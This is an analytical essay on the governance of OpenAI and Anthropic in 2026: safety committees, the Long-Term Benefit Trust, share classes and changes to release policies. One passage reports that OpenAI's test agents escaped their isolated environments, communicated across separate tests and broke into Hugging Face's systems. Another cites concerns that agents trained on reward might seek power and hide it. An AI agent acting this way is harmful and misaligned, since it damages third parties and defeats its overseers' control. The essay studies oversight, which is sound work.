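The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not to the company. The memorandum entitles it to a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes every test in the company's own rules. Its chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but may attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Bartlett called this a "pretty active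 role" for a minority shareholder's committee.

Those company rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which was still in force when OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026. It covers three kinds of AI ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and speeding up AI research. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

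Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at hacking. Staff test it against two thresholds. A "High" model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing such a model, whether or not it plans to release it.

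The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which recommends what safeguards the model needs. Management can accept or reject the recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates makes that decision, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Only the committee can overrule Altman or his delegate.

It is unclear whether the committee must approve each major release or only oversees management's decisions. If its approval is required, the committee can block a launch by doing nothing; otherwise, the launch can go ahead without it. The framework describes "oversight", whereas the later memorandum refers to approval. Kolter has referred in court to a "final review" by the committee, which suggests that in practice it looks at major models before release. The contract that would settle the matter is not public, and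 neither is the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers. The foundation's board can also change those powers, as long as it tells the attorney general in advance.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. In that case, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to stop further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, and it had not yet specified any.

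OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold, and much other work on Astra was waiting for stricter security. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new requirements. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

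The large run restarted on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. The company made its formal designation only after it had new safeguards to describe, so on a generous reading the duty to stop never took effect. On a stricter reading, the warning of 7 August should have stopped all work on Astra until the standards existed. Not For Private Gain complains, with what seems like good reason, that OpenAI improvised safeguards the framework was supposed to set beforehand. Still, OpenAI made a real sacrifice for caution by putting its largest training run on hold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that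 the company had begun to rewrite the framework.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating California's frontier AI law, SB 53, with an earlier release, GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The dispute was partly about whether the rules were clear. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

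In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with that law and with European rules. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But critics at Not For Private Gain point out that the legal penalties apply to the newer document, which they consider narrower. For example, the newer document largely covers models that outsiders can use, while the older one also covers models used only inside the company. OpenAI could therefore weaken its stricter rules in practice with less legal risk.

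### Has the committee stopped anything?

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", which Lopatto and Field also reported from the courtroom. He added that its requests for more data had led to delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

So the committee has some real influence. Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works, but he testified under oath, and his claim is specific enough to check against OpenAI's records. Still, the committee is not publicly known to have halted a release that Altman was determined to make, so its power to veto one on safety grounds remains untested. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Waiting a week for better data would be a small concession, and management may not have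 pushed back because the committee has never asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse. Kolter also described the committee as making requests rather than giving orders.

The committee's part in the Astra decisions is unclear. In the August announcement, OpenAI presented the pause as the company's own choice and did not mention the committee. The committee may have insisted on the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

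The other major episode of 2026 showed that power over releases does not prevent harm from models that have not been released. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing, which ran on unreleased models, had left their isolated test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had noticed as early as May that agents from separate tests were communicating, but did not grasp what this meant. In late June responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took a week after the break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible.

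Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. It had the authority to act on them, since the memorandum covers model development as well as release. But employees made the important decisions during ordinary work, weeks before any launch review. A committee can intervene in such decisions only if someone reports them promptly, and the directors of 2023 had complained that Altman kept them poorly informed. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

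Kolter's committee also has few ways to investigate for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping the foundation oversee the company. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the management that the committee is supposed to check. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff and may have been speaking loosely, but the description is still odd because the nonprofit has the power to halt every model OpenAI makes.

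The federal government, like the committee, can act as an outside check on a launch. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that federal officials raised security concerns about GPT-5.6. The government's request to stagger the release did not depend on OpenAI's charter. Because officials can use contracts and regulations, they may have more practical influence over timing than the foundation does.

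### Two boards with mostly the same members

At closing, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI said this would avoid "fragmented governance", but it also means that most of the people who would have to overrule the company are its own directors. They may approve a launch strategy for the company and later have to judge, for the foundation, whether it serves the mission.

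Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little real control of the business. But she told Stokel-Walker that because of the overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also warned that outsiders can hardly tell how well such a company is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little.

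Her praise holds up, because a foundation that picks the whole board and can block a release has far more power than a charity that only owns a lot of shares. Her worry about profits needs some qualification, since directors can admire a company's growth without being paid for it, and the charter forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. But the foundation has a financial interest of its own. Its warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, and its grants for curing diseases depend on the value of its shares, so a director could favour a profitable launch for purely charitable reasons. OpenAI has also given seats on both boards to David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

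Secrecy is the most serious of Aprill's concerns, because it makes the others impossible to settle. If OpenAI published the committee's contract and a list of the committee's interventions, outsiders could see whether directors who sit on both boards had ever ruled against the company. Not For Private Gain has asked for both, and for an account of whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI could answer in the annual report on its mission that it owes the public.

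The settlement also required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who serves only on its board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who attends OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote. His appointment plainly meets Delaware's condition of two foundation-only directors. California's text refers to a "current" director, which, read literally, means someone already on the board in October 2025. The difference probably matters little, since a newcomer from outside the company's board seems better for independence than a sitting director who leaves it.

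Christiano, for whom Yudkowsky made a partial exception in 2017, once led alignment research at OpenAI. He joined the Safety and Security Committee, which had four members in late 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he does not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", is on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

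Christiano argues that if AI systems can do all AI research, each improvement will make the next one faster, and six months could bring more progress in algorithms than almost the whole past decade. Developers also train their agents to get as much reward as possible, which he thinks could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and he thinks most people could die.

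At least one person with a vote on OpenAI's releases therefore takes the danger about as seriously as MIRI's standard requires, though he is less pessimistic about the odds. He says he is encouraged by how seriously his colleagues take it, but he is one member of a committee and may be outvoted. He described his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked people to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has given the public very little evidence of that kind.

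### Musk's attempt to undo the restructuring

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, wanted the courts to go much further than the attorneys general had. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit mission into a business, and he also sued Microsoft. He sought up to $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the conversion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

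Musk's argument about governance was that the nonprofit still existed but no longer mattered, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). A former director, an expert on nonprofits and Campbell each testified that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI denied the claims and said that Musk had at times pushed for a for-profit company, according to ABC7 News. By the time of the trial, Musk also owned a competitor, xAI.

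An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. That left the restructuring in place, with the two attorneys general as its main outside enforcers. The court did not have to decide whether the committee supervises OpenAI well, although most of what the public knows about the committee came from the trial.

### The proposal for limits on capability

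In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of restraint, in which AI labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only once developers have shown that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

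Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* successive words of a passage, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and a lower figure means better prediction. Labs could compare perplexities if they all used the same text and divided it the same way. But even an exact perplexity doesn't tell a lab whether the model would try to leave a test environment. Anthropic replied within days with its own figures and with objections to the measure.

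The proposal is hard to dismiss as publicity, since OpenAI had paused its largest training run three months earlier. But it depends on rivals agreeing, and each of them has a reason to wait for the others. OpenAI's own committee can already halt a model that every existing threshold would allow, without waiting for that agreement.

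## Anthropic's trust, its founders and who can overrule whom

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no equivalent of OpenAI's committee with a general power to halt a release. Its best-known safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects and removes a majority of the directors. The directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei is also one of seven founders who together have held a bare majority of the votes on most other shareholder business since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Who would win a dispute between the trust and the founders depends on details that Anthropic kept private until a few weeks before the listing.

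### The trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". In 2023 Anthropic announced the trust that replaced the committee, and called the trust an experiment that others should not copy yet.

Anthropic's argument started from the fact that only stockholders can hold directors to account, even at a public benefit corporation. Customers and suppliers can at least bargain with a company, but people harmed by a dangerous model may never have dealt with its maker. Anthropic therefore wanted "a different kind of stockholder", one that would judge directors partly by how they treated people other than stockholders.

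The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, meaning it exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit named people. It shares the aim in Anthropic's charter, which is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The five trustees hold no equity, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

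Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone. The stock would let the trust elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic reasoned that young companies work best with simple governance, and that a gradual start would leave room to correct mistakes. At the same time, it created a board seat for investors to fill.

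The trust also has a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the shares, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Notice gives the trustees time to object, but they can prevent a transfer only through the directors they elected.

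Anthropic expected most changes to the trust's rules to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. But it added a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, though Anthropic's announcement gave no percentages.

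Early critics complained that the trust agreement was secret and that the trust was slow to fill its board seats. The first complaint was serious because the failsafe lets stockholders rewrite the trust if enough of them agree. Without knowing how many were needed, outsiders could not tell whether the trust would survive a quarrel with stockholders. The agreement was still private on 7 October 2026, when loops called for its publication. Two weeks later, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as opaque. Anthropic published the agreement on 26 October, among the 33 exhibits to its stock market filing listed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

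The complaint about seats was also partly justified. Under the 2021 plan, the committee was due to elect its first director in 2023, but the trust's first appointee, Jay Kreps, did not join the board until 2024. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026, and Kreps resigned in May. The trust's appointees can therefore have held all four of its seats for a few weeks at most, and Kreps's seat was still empty in early October. Anthropic had not missed its four-year deadline, since that concerned the trust's right to elect a majority of the board. But the trust had elected only half of the directors then serving.

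### Five classes of stock

Anthropic completed its public offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus from late October, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
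| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Class F and Class T consist of one share each, and their powers do not overlap. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder questions and on the directors the trust does not elect, but no vote on the directors the trust elects. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the two holders together can fill the whole board.

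The seven founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not one of them, although Anthropic told Dina that it is "still fair" to call him a cofounder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

The charter fixes the founders' percentage of the vote, so they cannot lose their majority by selling shares. If Class A holders have a million votes in total, the Class F share has about 1,004,000, and that figure rises whenever the company issues more Class A stock. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders could give away 98% of their shares and still control the vote. Each has pledged to give away 80%.

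The founders also vote their own Class A shares, about 240 million each. If these make up a fraction *a* of all Class A votes, the founders together have

50.1% + (49.9% × *a*)

of the total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies that the seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company. Some of the other shares are nonvoting, so *a* is probably at least a tenth too, and the founders' real voting power is about 55% or more. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

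The founders control the Class F share's vote only when a majority of them agree. Otherwise it votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock, which leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Five founders would have to leave for that to happen, which could take decades.

The new arrangement weakens the investors' board seat, which Anthropic said in 2023 would represent investors' views "into the future". Founder LLC now has a majority in the election of every director outside the trust's group. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that neither the public nor big investors can outvote the seven founders.

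### Partners and employees

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest commercial backers and also supply it with computing power. They hold mainly Class N stock, which turns into voting stock if they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. The two companies have even less formal say over Anthropic's board than Microsoft had over OpenAI's in 2023.

Google and Amazon's practical influence over Anthropic comes from money and chips. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's money also depends on milestones. A long delay to an important model might therefore cost Anthropic funding as well as sales. Suppliers can influence a chief executive who knows what a missed target would cost, even without a vote at a shareholders' meeting. The amount at risk is hard to judge because Anthropic blacked out the targets in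 the published contracts.

Class E stock gives Anthropic's employees a vote on certain protections in the company's structure, though they lose the stock if they join a competitor. OpenAI's employees never had such a formal role. When 745 of them threatened to leave in November 2023, they had practical power but no vote. Anthropic's employee vote could make it harder for the founders to weaken the protections alone, but it could also help the founders if staff sided with them against the trust.

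### What happens after the founders

Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will become staggered. Its directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year, according to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* With seven directors, the groups might have two, two and three members.

Companies once used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one year's election gets only about a third of the board. At Anthropic, the Class T share, which has no expiry date, would already prevent such a buyer from electing a majority. The staggered terms would matter more if the trust lost that share. Anthropic has planned for this too. Its directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if a holder with no commitment to the mission acquired Class T, but that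 holder would choose most of the directors who interpret them.

If the founders left while the trust still existed, the trust would become considerably stronger. No other group would automatically have a majority of the general votes, and public shareholders could contest the three seats that the founders now control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic then. That could be too late to matter for safety, since the founders may well still be in charge when the most dangerous models arrive.

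### The trustees and directors

Public accounts disagree about who joined when, and both bodies had a vacancy in October 2026.

| Body | Members in October 2026 | Vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs | One of five seats, since August |
| Directors elected by the trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | One of four seats, since May |
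| Other directors | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (chair), Yasmin Razavi | None |

Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the financial crisis of 2008. Lichtenberg dates Bernanke's appointment to June, but Anthropic's announcement of 9 July (Anthropic 2026) is better evidence.

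Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the vacancy on the trust opened when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a rule against owning shares does little to keep trustees independent of management if they can move straight into a senior job at the company.

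Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. Liddell, a former White House official, and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trust chose them both, though neither is an AI researcher.

The trust's power also has the odd side effect of exempting Anthropic from Nasdaq's rules on independence. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, explains that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because a single holder, the trust, can elect most of the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. Stock exchanges assume that a controlling holder can look after itself, but Anthropic's is a group of four part-time trustees.

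### If the trust wanted a release stopped

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that is very good at hacking. Dario Amodei thinks the safeguards are adequate and wants to release it next week. The trustees think it should stay inside the company.

The trustees would first have to hear about the model. An ordinary product launch may not be the kind of major corporate change that requires advance notice, although the trustees do advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions. Without a firm right to be told, they could be as poorly informed as OpenAI's directors were in 2023.

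Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help attackers. The company's safety framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether the risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes one exception. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the danger that other companies' AI already poses, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

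In that case the trustees have something close to a safety veto, because they can withhold approval. But someone has to decide whether the report relies heavily on that argument. If the two officials who want to proceed make that decision, they can avoid needing the trustees' approval by basing their case on Anthropic's own safeguards.

Otherwise the trust has no direct way to stop the launch. Popular AI notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The Wall Street Journal article's claim that the trust could block important company decisions is true only in the narrow case above, or when the trust acts indirectly through the board.

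The trustees would next turn to the directors they elected. A board majority can order the chief executive to delay the launch, but with the board as it stood in October, the trust's three directors could at best force a three-three tie. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director without a conflict of interest. He would hardly need to, because the launch could go ahead unless a majority ordered a delay.

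So the trustees would need a fourth vote. They could persuade Razavi, or fill the empty seat with someone who shared their view. But Sharma found that one of the trust's four seats, unlike the other three, also needs approval from someone outside the trust. If that were the vacant seat, whoever held the right of approval could keep the trust one director short of a majority of the seven seats.

If any of the trust's own directors sided with Amodei, the trust could remove and replace them. The holder of a single share can usually do this by signing a document, so the legal step might take only a day. Finding people willing to join the board of a company worth over a trillion dollars to defy its chief executive would take longer. In 2026 the trust left a seat empty for more than four months, even without such a fight. Amodei wants to launch next week, and the trustees could probably act within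 days if they had candidates agreed and ready. Without them, the process would more likely take weeks or months.

A late intervention could still be worthwhile. Customers use Claude through systems that Anthropic or its partners run, so a new board could order the company to withdraw the model, though it could not undo an attack already carried out with it.

If Amodei ignored the order, the board could dismiss him, but the dismissal might not last, just as OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 did not. Anthropic's staff might back Amodei, and Amazon or Google might offer them jobs. He would also keep his place in Founder LLC unless he was removed under its rules. The new board would do much better than OpenAI's if it explained its reasons publicly and had a successor the staff trusted, perhaps another founder.

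### Who could rewrite the trust

Founder LLC could not vote out the trust's new directors. It could replace the other three, but the founders would still be in the minority. To overrule the trust's directors legally, they would have to change the trust itself.

Under Delaware's ordinary rules, directors must propose a change to the charter before shareholders can vote on it, and a class of stock gets its own vote on changes that damage its rights. A board controlled by the trust would be very unlikely to propose abolishing the trust. loops examined the charter in force before the listing and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. They could convert Class T into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes. He inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement.

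Mowshowitz's claim that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust fits the 2023 failsafe, and the employees' new voting stock would be a natural way to put the failsafe into practice. But this supports at most a power to change the trust's rules or end it. Founder LLC and the holders of Class E have no general right to reverse the trust's choice of directors or its refusal to approve a risk report. This difference matters in a dispute over one release, since changing the rules of a listed company usually takes weeks. It matters much less for the trust's long-term independence, because trustees who know that the founders and staff could abolish their powers may avoid a fight with them.

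Some reports put the required supermajority at 85%, a figure that appears in neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor the cover of its prospectus. Even if the figure is right, its effect depends on which shares count. If it means 85% of all general votes, the founders start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points from the remaining 49.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own. Holders of just over 30% of Class A votes could then keep the trust in place.

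But the count might leave out the Class F share. The founders would then need 85% of the Class A votes, and holders of just over 15% could protect the trust. The agreement does leave out Class F from the count of votes a shareholder needs to sue. Whether or not Class F counts, the founders and employees could not reach the threshold without many outside investors unless they owned most of the Class A stock themselves. Mowshowitz's claim would be hard to sustain under an 85% rule of this kind, but it is much more plausible if the founders and the employees each vote as a separate class. Anthropic could end the uncertainty by briefly explaining the rule in plain English.

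Sharma reports that the voting trustees, the company and Founder LLC each have a right to enforce the trust's terms. Other shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and they must keep them throughout the lawsuit. At a company valued at around $1.5 trillion, such a stake would cost on the order of $100 billion, and buyers in the offering could not qualify before November 2027. The public, whom the trust exists to benefit, is not among those Sharma lists. The founders could use Founder LLC's right to argue in court that trustees who blocked a release had failed in their duty to balance profit against the public good.

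### Protection from investors, and from whom else

The best argument for Anthropic's structure is that it protects the company from investors. A fund that wants a model released before the end of the quarter cannot vote out the directors who delayed it, and neither can Amazon or Google. Few public companies have even the first of these protections. The trustees also will not get richer if the launch succeeds. The structure lets Daniela Amodei and her colleagues lose money for the sake of safety, which they may sincerely want to be able to do.

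It does less to protect the public from the founders. At the offering price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and a founder who gave away 80% would still have $4 billion. Founders may also want to launch for reasons other than money, such as believing that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead. The trust is meant to check the founders, so its independence from them matters more than its independence from investors.

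The founders helped to choose the first five trustees in 2023, when Anthropic's board made the selection, and critics object to this. Their objection has weakened because four of the five have left and the trustees have elected their own successors. But people who choose their successors tend to pick others like themselves, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its leaders influence the choice. Cuéllar's move into management is stronger evidence of closeness between the trust and the company than anything about the original selection.

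The objection about expertise has grown stronger. Anthropic still describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano was plainly an expert in AI safety. The four trustees as of October 2026 have distinguished careers in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems fair.

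A defender could reply that the trustees do not need to run the tests themselves. Bernanke has made decisions in a crisis with incomplete information, and Narasimhan, whom the trust put on the board, runs a company in an industry that often has to abandon products that turn out to be harmful. These are useful backgrounds for someone who has to tell a chief executive to wait. But trustees who cannot judge a risk assessment have to trust the people who wrote it, and in a real dispute those would be the people asking to go ahead. At least one trustee with Christiano's training, and a small staff who reported only to the trust, would help a great deal. The present membership would very probably fail Yudkowsky's "adequate" standard, which requires everyone in command to fully grasp how hard alignment is.

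Sharma's main concern is that Anthropic has not said clearly enough how disagreements among management, the board and the trust would be resolved. According to the prospectus, Anthropic decides on releases case by case and may delay, restrict or withhold a model, and the safety and risk committee "helps" to oversee these decisions. The Responsible Scaling Policy names the two officials who make the final judgment in most cases, so the normal procedure is fairly clear, but it is unclear what happens when the trust thinks those two are wrong. OpenAI's foundation committee can halt a release in such a dispute without first persuading a board or replacing its members.

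Anthropic could fix much of this without changing its share structure. It could let the trust pause any release for, say, 30 days, which would give the trustees time to question staff and, if necessary, replace directors. The trust could also report any disagreement publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* already closes with a commentary from the trust, which would be a natural place to disclose whether the trustees had ever opposed a launch and what the company did next.

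## Anthropic's safety decisions under commercial pressure

No dispute over a model between Anthropic's trustees and its founders has become public, so the best test of Anthropic's governance structure is what the company did in 2026, when it had strong reasons to sell as much as it could. In October, Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in cash. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which was slower growth than before. Anthropic can honour its commitments only if it keeps growing quickly, and each delayed model makes that harder.

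### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company has revised it often. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of the company's released models and its most capable internal ones, and colleagues then look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, make the final decision. They send the report, the internal criticism and their decision to the board and the trust only afterwards, except in the narrow case where both bodies must approve the report.

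Since April 2026 the trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly on training, tests and safeguards. That makes the trustees less likely to miss a dangerous model, although the policy sets no timetable for the briefings. By August the trustees had not asked for a review. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in their place he would at least ask for one next time.

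The policy is supposed to restrain the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but they also propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, which has no vote.

### The promise to pause alone

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, regardless of what others did, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The promise was still in place in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

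Anthropic gave this up on 24 February 2026. The policy now has one list of safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong case for safety, but only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic would then delay until its own were as good. In April it added that it might also consider pausing in other circumstances.

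Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for withdrawing the promise. Tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially for biological weapons. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. On this last point, Anthropic cited a RAND Corporation finding that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Withdrawing the promise openly was better than weakening it in that way.

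Mowshowitz complains that such promises were meant to commit a company to a course of action before it was rushing to release something. He wants labs to honour a threshold even when they think a particular model should not count, and to give up something significant to do so. He no longer takes the documents literally. He expects a lab to move a line if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be careful with an obviously dangerous model even if it stays just below the line. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made seemingly good release decisions. If he is right on both counts, the public is relying mainly on the judgment of a few executives, and the written policy adds less than it appears to.

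If the February rewrite followed the present procedure, the board had to approve it. Directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority of the board. Anthropic mentioned neither the board nor the trust in its announcement, so it is unclear whether any trustee objected.

### Smaller changes

Anthropic records the later revisions, and some earlier ones, in a changelog.

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
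|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Security standard excludes only insiders who are highly sophisticated and working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk |
| May 2026 | Broader definition of help with novel biological and chemical weapons | Counts only a model that can replace scarce experts | Closer match to the threat that matters |
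| July 2026 | Unclear whether AI-driven research counts if overall progress is steady | It does not count | A steady trend may well continue without speeding up |
| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the unredacted Risk Report | At least 200 employees see it | Sensitive information at a growing company |

Mowshowitz worries that the new weapons definition ignores other ways a model could help, but he finds the new research threshold acceptable, though harder to understand. The narrower circulation of Risk Reports deserves more attention. Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full version to object if the public one leaves out too much, and a group of 200 will include fewer people willing to complain than the whole staff would.

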